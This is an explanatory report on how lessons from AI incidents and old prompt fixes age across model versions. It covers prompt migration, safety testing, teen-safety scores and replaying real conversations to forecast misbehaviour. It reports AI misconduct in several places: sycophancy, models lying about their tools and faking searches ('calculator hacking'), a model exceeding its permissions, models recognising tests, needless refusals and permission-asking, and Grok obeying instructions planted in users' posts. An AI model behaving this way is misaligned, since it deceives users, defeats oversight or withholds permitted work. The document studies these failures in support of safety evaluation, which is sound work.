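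Google describes a similar problem with instructions meant to prevent made-up answers. A blanket "do not infer" or "do not guess" can make Gemini 3 fail at basic logic or arithmetic, so Google suggests telling the model to calculate and deduce from the supplied text but not to add outside information. Such wording can still suit other tasks, and Google uses "Do not assume or infer" in a sample prompt for reporting facts exactly as a document gives them.

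### What developers now advise removing

All three companies publish advice for programmers moving to newer models. The table draws on Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* and *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, and Google's notes on Gemini 3.5 and advice on Gemini 3.

| Old instruction | Newer model | What can go wrong | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Uses the tool too often | "Use this tool when..." |
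| Add a final verification step | Claude Opus 5 | Checks its work too much | Remove |
| "Only report high-severity issues" (in code review) | Claude Opus 5 | Reports fewer bugs | Ask for everything and filter it later |
| "Ask first", several times over | GPT-5.6 | Asks permission for safe, expected actions | State the rule once |
| "Be concise" | GPT-5.6 | Answers too briefly | Keep only if it still helps |
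| "Do not infer" | Gemini 3 | Fails at simple deductions | Exclude outside information instead |
| Elaborate prompts that force step-by-step reasoning | Gemini 3.x | Analyses too much | Use a simpler prompt and set the thinking level |

The code review line is probably the most dangerous of these because users can't notice a bug report that the model left out, whereas they do notice when a model keeps asking permission. A programmer may have added the line because an older model raised too many false alarms. Anthropic says most of Opus 5's extra findings are real bugs, so the old line now hides useful warnings.

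Moving to a newer model can mean adding instructions as well as removing them. Anthropic advises removing requests for verification on Opus 5, but its *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explicit self-checking on long tasks, using separate agents to do the checking. Opus 5 also tends to give too many progress updates, while Fable 5.1 gives too few, so an instruction that quietens Opus 5 could leave a Fable 5.1 user unaware of what the model is doing. In 2025, Anthropic warned that customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier Claude models might have to ask for it explicitly with Claude 4.

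The companies also keep recommending new fixes. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* supplies a prompt telling it to "bias towards action". If a later model acts more readily by default, the same prompt could cause it to take unwanted actions. Anthropic asks programmers to assume that any technique naming a specific model was measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

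### Extra text, delay and needless refusals

Even a harmless leftover fix makes every request more expensive and usually slower, because the model has to process its text each time. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one.

OpenAI tried leaner system prompts with GPT-5.6 on a sample of its internal tests of coding agents. Scores rose by roughly 10–15%, total tokens fell by 41–66% and cost fell by 33–67%. OpenAI warns that results will vary with the work. Leaner prompts can also leave out repetition and surplus examples that were never fixes, so removing outdated fixes probably accounts for only part of the gain.

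Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. One of the rules it removed was to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic had accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, for example in very complex code. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the comments in the surrounding code.

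Old rules can also contradict newer ones. Anthropic's staff read records of their own use of Claude Code and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder first. OpenAI found that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file, which holds instructions for a particular kind of task, may make GPT-6 Astra pause early, and it strongly recommends auditing such files.

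Some instructions written for older models cause newer ones to refuse requests. Programmers used to tell models to write out their reasoning, which can improve answers and makes them easier to check. On Fable 5, the same instruction can trigger a safeguard against people extracting the model's internal reasoning. Fable 5 then declines the request, and an application set up to handle refusals passes it to the older Opus 4.8. A customer who kept the instruction may therefore pay to switch to Fable 5 and still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

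An outdated fix can also fail outright. Some programmers got around needless refusals by prefilling, which means writing the start of Claude's answer for it. Anthropic now says that Claude refuses more appropriately. Since the 4.6 models, its API has returned an error when a request prefills the answer, so this failure is at least easy to notice.

### Moving Tursio from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1

Tursio sells a search application that turns plain-English questions into database queries. The application ran on GPT-4-32k from 2023 and made an average of 33 language model calls per question. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when the company used its old prompts with newer models.

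| Model | Prompts | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | Old | 100% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Old | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Old | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | Rewritten | 100% |

If the tests were typical of customers' questions, the two-point drop would have meant 20 failures in every thousand. Tursio had presumably adjusted its old prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test, so almost any other model would have done a little worse. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was weaker.

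GPT-4 was good at guessing what a short prompt left unsaid. GPT-4.1 followed prompts more literally and might not put results in order when a question asked about a trend "over time". It also confused column names with values, for instance by putting underscores in values. The old prompt asked for underscores in column names, so GPT-4.1 may have applied that instruction too widely, though Tripathi and colleagues don't identify the cause.

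Tursio fixed the failures by adding text to its prompts. It specified the output format, told the model to infer columns that the question only implied, and gave worked examples. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. A company that had read only the advice about Claude Code and cut its prompts by 80% would probably have made things worse.

The first migration took a couple of months. The engineers cut that to a couple of weeks by writing 110 test questions based on customers' real use and rewriting only the prompts that failed. They needed to move faster because OpenAI had given a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview.

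### Fixes that still work

Many old prompts still work well on new models. Google says most applications need few changes for its latest models, but that it's hard to predict without testing which ones will need more. Anthropic expects prompts for Opus 4.8 to work well on Opus 5, and its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says the same of prompts for Fable 5.

Safety instructions can remain useful even on a model that behaves well by default. In its July 2026 safety report on Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model already gave few harmful answers, but the safety instructions in the system prompt of its Claude.ai chatbot still improved how the model handled harmful requests. Likewise, the plain instruction to put truth ahead of agreement reduced sycophancy in three generations of Gemini.

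The Claude Code result is weaker evidence for cutting safeguards than for cutting style rules. Anthropic originally used strong guidance to avoid worst cases such as deleted files. An ordinary set of coding tests can show whether a model writes good comments, but it would almost never detect a disaster that happens once in a million sessions.

### When is a fix worth keeping?

A developer can weigh both mistakes with a simple rule. Keep the fix if

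p × H > C

where p is the chance that the failure is still live, meaning that it would occur without the fix, H is the harm the fix would prevent if so, and C is what the fix costs to run. H and C have to cover the same period and use the same unit, such as dollars a year.

Suppose an assistant handles 12 million conversations a year, and that 1 million tokens of prompt cost $1. The following numbers are all invented.

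The old model kept using the word "whimsical", so the developer's system prompt has a 50-token line forbidding it. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model has the same habit. If it does, then without the line the word will appear in 24,000 conversations a year and do about five cents' worth of damage in each, or $1,200 in all. The line's expected benefit is therefore 0.2 × $1,200 = $240 a year. It adds 600 million tokens a year, which cost $600, so the developer should drop it.

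The old model occasionally gave parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine, so the developer added a 300-token instruction that makes the assistant look up the product's label. The developer is 98% sure the new model doesn't need it. But if it does, removing the instruction will seriously injure one child a year on average, a harm the developer values at $5 million. The expected benefit of keeping the instruction is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000. The text costs $3,600, and the extra searches and delay cost another $20,000, so the developer should keep the instruction.

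| | Odd word | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the failure is live (p) | 20% | 2% |
| Yearly harm prevented if it is (H) | $1,200 | $5,000,000 |
| Expected benefit (p × H) | $240 | $100,000 |
| Running cost (C) | $600 | $23,600 |
| Chance at which benefit equals cost (C ÷ H) | 50% | About 0.5% |
| Decision | Drop | Keep |

The fix for the odd word is still the one to drop, even though it is ten times as likely to be needed. The row for C ÷ H is useful when nobody can estimate p precisely, because the developer only has to decide whether the chance of a wrong dose is above about 0.5%, not whether it is 2% or 5%.

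Anthropic has a real instruction much like the invented one. If users might ask an application about medicine doses, Anthropic tells programmers to add a block of text that makes Claude take a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine from the label, not from memory. Anthropic accepts that this adds delay and search costs. Programmers have to use the block written for their model, so the lesson stays the same across Claude models but the wording changes.

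C also includes the harm a fix does to good answers, so even a fix for a grave failure may not be justified. Suppose the invented instruction made the assistant refuse 10,000 reasonable questions a year from adults about their own medicine, at a cost of $10 each. The running cost would rise from $23,600 to $123,600, and the fix would no longer be worth keeping in that form. The developer could narrow it instead of removing it. One version of Anthropic's block does this by telling Claude to give adults the standard dose as usual.

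H should include only the harm that this fix prevents. If a separate filter already catches nine in ten wrong doses, the instruction prevents only a tenth as much harm, and its expected benefit falls to $10,000, well below its cost. But several fixes can each look unnecessary because the others exist, and a developer who removes them all for that reason will have no protection left, so the developer has to recalculate after each removal.

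### Setting a fix aside without deleting it

A fix that isn't worth running today may be needed again when the next model arrives. Yash, Roy and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Towards Reversible Forgetting*, propose a way for AI agents in companies to put obsolete knowledge away recoverably. Each item in the agent's memory is in one of three states:

- Active knowledge influences the agent's work.
- Dormant knowledge stays in storage but normally has no influence.
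- Retired knowledge can't return unless a person allows it.

The paper gives an example from finance. An agent learns warning thresholds in a calm market, but they would set off far too many alerts in a crisis. The system suspends them during the crisis and restores them when the market calms down.

To decide when to move an item, the system scores how relevant it is and keeps a running average:

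new average = ρ × old average + (1 − ρ) × latest score

With ρ at 0.8, an old average of 0.7 and a latest score of 0.2 give a new average of 0.6, so one low score has only a limited effect. An item becomes dormant only after its average has stayed below a low threshold several times in a row. To return, it must stay above a higher threshold and pass a background trial, in which the system checks whether the item would improve results before letting it affect any. The gap between the two thresholds stops items from switching back and forth. The system records every move in a ledger, with the reason and evidence.

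Yash and colleagues call these features "design hypotheses, not demonstrated advantages", and they report no experiments. They designed the system for an agent's memory, but a developer could also remove a line from a system prompt, store it with the test that once justified it, and run that test on each new model. This suits fixes for odd word choices better than fixes for wrong doses. A removed fix protects nobody, and if the failure is rare but grave, a child might be injured before anyone learns that the fix was still needed.

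A much simpler archive already exists. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes the past and current system prompts of its Claude apps, with a page for each model. The page for Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt from October 2025 and a revised one from January 2026. But readers can't tell from the old wording alone what a line was for. Anthropic recommends having agents that keep notes on their work record why each correction mattered, and developers could likewise record the reason for each line they add to a system prompt.

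## Which kinds of lesson stay valid longest?

In the cases described so far, model-specific lessons went out of date soonest. Lessons about how to test and release models, or about why a type of failure happens, have mostly stayed valid. But a lesson can stay valid for years without helping anyone, either because developers don't act on it or because it is too vague to guide a decision.

### What would make each kind expire

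A model-specific lesson stays valid until the fault it addresses goes away, which may happen before or after a new version is released. The fault depends on the model's training and the software around it, and a developer can change either without releasing a new generation. Bing's turn limit apparently became unnecessary after Microsoft changed the surrounding software. GPT-5's replies to deluded users improved between August and October 2025 under the same name. The plain instruction to put truth ahead of agreement, however, worked on three generations of Gemini, because all three flattered users without it.

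Process-level lessons depend on how a developer builds, tests and releases models, so a new model alone doesn't make them obsolete. They stop being valid when a test no longer separates good models from bad ones, or when the developer drops the practice they apply to. For example, a rule about who may edit the system prompt would be useless to a company that stopped using system prompts.

A lesson about a class of failures stays valid as long as the cause of those failures remains in anything the developer does. For example, user approval can reward flattery, and OpenAI could discard that lesson only if approval no longer influenced training at all, including through AI judges that imitate human taste.

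### The cases compared

| Lesson | Kind | What happened later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins: tell GPT-5.5 not to mention them | Model-specific | OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex | Probably outdated |
| GPT-4o: go back to the March version | Model-specific | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Outdated |
| Sydney: stop after five turns | Model-specific | Microsoft allowed 30 turns by June 2023 | Outdated |
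| Claude Code: write no comments by default | Model-specific | Anthropic dropped the rule for newer models | Outdated |
| Gemini: put truth ahead of agreement | Model-specific | The instruction worked on three generations | Still valid |
| GPT-4o: test for sycophancy before launch | Process-level | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 but not for some later models | Still valid; later use unclear |
| GPT-4o: let poor behaviour block a launch | Process-level | OpenAI released later models with worse results on some tests | Still valid; unclear whether acted on |
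| Sydney: test long conversations | Process-level | OpenAI added long simulated conversations in March 2026 | Not acted on for years |
| Grok: review every prompt change | Process-level | Old code added retired instructions | Acted on only in part |
| GPT-4o: user approval can reward flattery | Failure-class | OpenAI had discussed the risk before the update | Not acted on in time |
| Goblins: a rewarded style can spread | Failure-class | OpenAI still trains with rewards | Still valid |
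| Sydney: long conversations can pull a chatbot out of character | Failure-class | Most models in later studies still drifted | Acted on only in part |
| Grok: strangers' posts can control a reply | Failure-class | Grok repeated text from user profiles in August 2026 | Not acted on at first |

Four of the five model-specific lessons are outdated or probably outdated, and none of the other eight are. This is partly true by definition, because a lesson that names a model can hardly stay valid after that model is replaced. The incidents are also famous ones from a few companies. The oldest dates from 2023, so nobody yet knows whether the broader lessons will stay valid for ten years.

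The developer acted late or only in part on five of the eight broader lessons, and for those five this has been a bigger problem than the lessons going out of date.

None of the verdicts is "forgotten", probably mainly because forgetting rarely leaves the kind of public evidence that neglect often does, such as a warning or a dated promise. The people in charge at the time may have forgotten some of the lessons marked as not acted on.

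### A test that did not stop a launch

A process-level lesson can seem to be working because the procedure is still being run, even if the results change nothing. OpenAI's tests for users under 18 are a good example.

OpenAI introduced these tests in August 2026. They use some of the hardest examples from real conversations, including some where a user tries to get around the rules, and they apply stricter standards than OpenAI sets for adults. The topics include self-harm, eating disorders, graphic violence, sexual content, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. In September, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories that OpenAI reported. OpenAI had built new protections for teenagers into Astra's post-training.

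Results were worse the next month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report dated 7 October, gives GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released, a score of 0.904 on sexual content for under-18s, against 0.984 for the previous model. If the scores are shares of acceptable responses, as in OpenAI's similar tests, unacceptable responses rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%.

Luna is a smaller, cheaper relative of Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it had trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's. One model therefore improved and another got worse after similar training, although OpenAI compared them with different predecessors. A developer that has built a lesson into its training still has to check each model in the family.

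How much the drop means depends partly on the size of the test. With 100 conversations per model, it would amount to about eight extra failures, which would seldom happen by chance. With 30, it would be two or three, which could easily happen by chance.

OpenAI usually cautions that these tests concentrate on difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. ChatGPT also has safeguards outside the model that limit what teenagers see. For both reasons, the scores don't show that Luna gives one teenager in ten an unacceptable answer. But neither the choice of cases nor the safeguards explain why a new model would do worse than an old one on the same kind of difficult case.

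In August, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI said it released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses on that subject. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

OpenAI had also let results from live users outweigh a warning in April 2025, which led to the sycophantic GPT-4o. The reasoning in August 2026 was better because the company looked for harmful responses, not just answers that users liked. But a trial can still miss rare, serious failures, which simulated conversations are partly meant to catch.

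The day after the Luna results, Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that the group, Common Sense Media, had found failures in five key areas. At the end of October, OpenAI promised to cut practical information about weapons for under-18s and to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The Luna score was about sexual content, so those promises don't show that it changed anything. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another Luna update dated 29 October, so the score may no longer describe the model in use.

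### What a test is worth if it doesn't decide the launch

Such a test is still useful because it reveals a decline and gives engineers a target. The scores below, where higher is better, come from OpenAI's August report and cover general tests, not the ones for teenagers.

| Model | Gore | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.812 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.604 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.797 | 0.875 |
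| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.827 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.765 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.865 | 0.932 |

GPT-5.5 Instant scored much worse on gore than the model before it, and OpenAI's May update recovered almost all of the loss. The scores don't establish whether the test prompted the repair. If it did, the lesson helped, but only after people had spent time using the worse model. The self-harm scores rose during the spring and stayed up in both GPT-5.6 models, so this improvement seems to have carried over.

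Blocking every launch that shows a decline would be a poor rule. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a decline by luck alone. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, so the rule would stop most launches of models that were no worse. It would also delay improvements. The August release that did worse on simulated self-harm conversations made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor, including on medical questions.

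A developer could instead set a minimum score for each test before seeing the results, with the highest minimums where a failure would do the most harm. OpenAI writes that it tests its models without the product's other safeguards to ensure that their behaviour meets its "safety bar", but the August report gives no figure for that bar. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Luna met the bar on sexual content or OpenAI made an exception.

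A bad test result can also lead to a repair. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that two models had become easier to jailbreak, so before release it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that this only partly solved the problem.

With its under-18 tests, OpenAI has acted on the lesson that it should measure how its models treat teenagers. It is harder to judge whether the company has acted on the lesson from April 2025, that poor behaviour can block a launch. Rather than ignoring the Luna result, the company may have weighed it carefully and decided that the model was safe enough.

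### How process-level lessons go out of date

Tests often stop being useful because models get too good at them. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection from its GPT-6 Astra report because recent models had "saturated" them, scoring so close to perfect that the tests could no longer distinguish between models. The replacement may not last long either, since success against instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The lesson that developers should test for prompt injection is still valid because attackers keep inventing new methods, but the narrower lesson that they should run those two tests is outdated.

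Old tests can also make new models look better than they are. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used attacks that other AI models had designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models predictably did worse. OpenAI took half of the attacks from a system that it hadn't used to produce training data, so the results would have shown if Astra resisted only the familiar kind of attack. A test also becomes less useful if the model recognises it as a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra did.

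Some procedures last because the developer keeps changing their contents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, came out a year after OpenAI created its tests for emotional reliance and mental health. It has one section on a later version of those tests, which uses simulated conversations, and another on a newer benchmark called MentalHealthBench.

OpenAI also tests new models on conversations that users of earlier ones flagged for factual errors. This turns lessons about single models into a procedure that OpenAI can update by replacing older complaints with newer ones. But if a model's errors are partly random, an equally good new model will look better on conversations chosen because the earlier one got them wrong. This bias probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, because its error rate fell by about as much on two sets of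 prompts that OpenAI hadn't built from complaints.

A procedure can come too late when companies change how they use models. Testing before launch was early enough when a model could do little until the public had it. Developers now use new models as coding agents inside the company first, where a model can cause damage before any launch. A developer that waited until just before launch to test would be testing after the danger had begun. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a period of restricted internal use and tests that a model had to pass before more staff could use it.

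Developers can also fail to follow a procedure that is still up to date. Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limits. Less than a year later, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information (Fortune, 2025). A spokesperson said the model had been tested before release, so Google may have skipped only the publication step.

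In October 2026, Google disclosed that a training penalty had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning, a practice researchers had already warned against. This can happen even when everyone remembers the warning, if nothing in the training software checks for the mistake.

### Sorting failures by durability

One university course sorts AI failures into three groups by how durable they are. Patched failures no longer affect users of current models. Failures that need workflow design require people to arrange their work around them, for example by having someone check the output. Structural failures come from the way the models work, so an ordinary update won't remove them.

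The course's categories resemble the three kinds of lesson, but they sort failures, and a single failure can teach several lessons. They help users decide what to watch out for today. A developer deciding what to keep when the model changes would get more help from the three kinds of lesson.

The difference matters most for patched failures. A user can reasonably stop worrying about a patched failure, but the developer can't, because the patch may be all that prevents it. False bookings could return in Fern, the invented restaurant-booking assistant, if its engineers treated them as patched and stopped checking for them in the next model's reward signal.

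Lessons about workflow design are similar to process-level lessons, except that the user or deployer often has to do the work. Invented citations belong in two categories because the leading models now almost never produce them, but journal editors still need a procedure for checking references.

Structural failures produce failure-class lessons, but many of these lessons are about other kinds of causes. For example, OpenAI rewarded the Nerdy personality for mentioning goblins, though nothing about language models required it to. The general lesson, that a rewarded style can spread, applies to any developer who makes a similar choice.

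People can also easily call a failure structural too soon. Language models read text as tokens, not letters, which was a plausible structural explanation for why they miscounted the r's in "strawberry". But when Queen and Zou repeated old tests, letter counting was among the failures that no longer occurred. Models still read tokens, but developers found ways around the limitation. The label "structural" is best treated as a prediction that a failure will last, with a date attached so that someone can check it.

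### Do general lessons last because they are vague?

A lesson can stay valid just because no result could contradict it, so longevity alone is poor evidence that a lesson is any good. "Be careful when you change a model" will never go out of date, but it won't stop a bad launch, because the people involved already think they are being careful.

OpenAI could have recorded the GPT-4o episode in several ways:

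| Wording | When it expires | What it tells an engineer to do |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful with updates | Never | Nothing in particular |
| Changes that look good separately can do harm together | When developers stop combining changes | Test the combination, not only each change |
| The new signals in this update weakened the main reward signal | When training changes | Rebalance these signals |

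The middle wording is general, but it still implies that testing the combined changes will sometimes reveal a fault that separate tests missed. If developers tested this way for years and never found such a fault, they would have good reason to drop the lesson.

A failure-class lesson that makes a specific claim can also be wrong, which is different from becoming outdated. Microsoft's diagnosis that long sessions confuse the model was specific enough to test, and later work pointed more to the subject of the conversation. Researchers have also cast doubt on the usual explanation of sycophancy, that it comes mostly from preference data. In both cases the explanation changed, though the models may have behaved the same way all along. A developer that kept the old explanation would continue to fix the wrong thing.

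The objection from vagueness therefore applies to only some general lessons. A developer can identify them by asking what decision a lesson would change and what evidence would count against it. The objection doesn't apply to the lesson from Grok that strangers' posts can control a reply. That lesson gives xAI a reason to treat those posts as untrusted, and repeated failed attacks by capable testers would be evidence that the danger had passed.

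A short-lived lesson can also be worth as much as a lasting one. To use invented numbers, suppose the line in Fern 2's system prompt prevents 40 false bookings a month for the six months the model stays in service, or 240 in all. If the general lesson about rewarding claims of success leads to slightly better designs that prevent two false bookings a month for ten years, it also prevents 240. A developer therefore shouldn't neglect specific fixes just because they will expire.

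The general lesson and the test that uses failing booking software are most useful together. If the engineers store both with the system prompt line, any one of the three can become outdated while the others stay valid. When the booking software changes and the test no longer works, the engineers can use the general lesson to work out what the new test has to catch.

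## How can a developer or deployer check whether an old lesson still applies?

The most direct check is to repeat the original failure on the new model, once with the old fix in place and once without it. The two runs together can turn out in four ways:

| Without the fix | With the fix | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The model still needs the fix, and the fix works |
| Passes | Passes | The fix may be unnecessary |
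| Fails | Fails | The lesson is still valid, but this fix no longer works |
| Passes | Fails | The fix now causes the failure |

A developer or deployer has to run the model both with the fix and without it to check whether the model still needs the fix and whether the fix still works.

Both runs should use the same conversations. Suppose the engineers of Fern, the fictional restaurant-booking assistant, send 400 conversations to Fern 3 with and without the system prompt's line about confirmation numbers. In 384 of them, the line makes no difference. In 14, Fern 3 invents a booking only when the line is missing, and in two, only when it is present. If the line had no effect, each of those 16 conversations would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. The line therefore still helps, though the engineers should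 read the two conversations where it seems to have caused the error.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as scientists study animals and people, by changing their conditions in a controlled way and observing what they do. They also warn that very different behaviour can produce the same result, as when one negotiator wins a discount by persuasion and another by threats. Fern's engineers should therefore compare the assistant's message with the restaurant's booking record, since a polite, accurate-sounding message misled them the first time.

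OpenAI used an old failure in this way when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra's result is informative because the older model still failed the test.

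### How many clean conversations are enough?

A small re-test can easily miss a failure that was rare in the old model. Suppose Fern 2 announced a non-existent booking in 1 of 200 ordinary conversations, or 0.5%. The engineers try Fern 3 without the fix in 200 conversations and see no false bookings. If the failure rate were still 0.5%, they would have had a 37% chance of seeing none (0.995^200).

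To find out what a clean test does rule out, they can look for the highest failure rate, p, that would still give a clean run of n conversations 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate p is close to 3 ÷ n for small p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean conversations | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean run if the rate is still 0.5% |
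|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 37% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

After 200 clean conversations, Fern 3 could still be failing three times as often as Fern 2 did. The engineers need about 600 clean conversations to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to Fern 2's rate, and about 6,000 to show that the rate has fallen to a tenth of Fern 2's. If one of the 600 conversations fails, the bound rises to about 0.8%.

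The old rate is itself uncertain, because one failure in 200 conversations is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 2.8%. The engineers should look for more of Fern 2's conversations before they use 0.5% as the baseline.

The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the engineers tested six hundred rewordings of one request to one restaurant, they would learn a lot about that request but very little about other requests.

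Engineers who know what triggers a failure can test for it with far fewer conversations. Suppose the booking software returned an error in 1 of 40 conversations, and Fern 2 invented a booking after one in five of those errors, or in 1 of 200 conversations overall. The engineers can set the software to fail every time. If Fern 3 still invented a booking after one error in five, it would have only about a 4% chance of getting through 14 such conversations without inventing one, so 14 clean conversations are good evidence of improvement. But the test covers only software errors, so it will miss the problem if Fern 3 has started to invent bookings when a restaurant is slow to reply.

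Short tests take few resources, as Parikh's tests across developers showed, so running 600 of them needn't be a burden. Tests that use conversations of several hundred messages take more. For an assistant with 12 million conversations a year, even 600 tests without a failure are compatible with 60,000 failures a year, so if the failure is grave, the developer still has to weigh its harm against the drawbacks of keeping the fix.

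### Replaying real conversations through the new model

A developer that already has a chatbot in service can test a new model on what people really ask. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this:

1. They drew conversations at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and cut each one off after a message from the user.
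2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. An AI grader counted the kinds they already knew about, and its count became the forecast.
5. After the release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to see how good the forecast had been.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million de-identified conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test because the researchers committed to them before looking at the real results, though they revised the forecasts after the release, when they had improved the replay software.

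The table shows five of the 20, in incidents per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
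| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled. A developer that trusted that forecast would have dropped a lesson just as it became more important. Errors this large are unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15.

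Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, compared the result with its known rates, and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer can run the same check on its current model before launching a new one. If the replay can't reproduce the rates already measured for the current model, there is little reason to trust its forecasts for the new one.

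The study also suggests that running a file of old failures on each new model can show only that a failure is still possible, not whether it has become more or less common. OpenAI has such a file, made up of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The replay got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and the file of difficult prompts in only seven. For example, violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the difficult prompts pointed to a rise. Thirteen cases are few, but the result makes sense, because a model can get worse on the prompts that made its predecessor misbehave and better on everything else.

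On average, the replay predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave no better than simply assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2, and that assumption was more accurate for nine of the 20 behaviours. The replay was more useful where the rate had changed a lot, which is also where a lesson is most likely to be out of date. It was more accurate in eight of 11 such cases.

Replay can't settle every question about an old lesson. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The new model also writes only one reply, following earlier replies from the old model, so replay can't show whether the new model would have kept a troubled user's conversation from going wrong. Williams and colleagues tried replaying several turns and found no meaningful gain in accuracy, but they were forecasting average rates, not studying long delusional conversations.

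Coding agents' sessions are harder to replay because the agents act on files and networks that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses in a trial with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. At first, a model that compared real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when they gave the imitating model a copy of the code from the time of the session, past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

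Most companies that deploy a model can't see its developer's records, but some have their own. Those companies can combine both methods by replaying their customers' conversations through the new model twice, with and without a line of the system prompt. A company with no records can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations through five OpenAI models. With GPT-5.1, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although nobody had seen that behaviour when the conversations took place.

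Old public conversations are a less accurate guide than recent private ones. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own data. WildChat's errors were also about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the other kinds, so it suits lessons about conversation much better than lessons about tools.

### Putting a date and a version on the result

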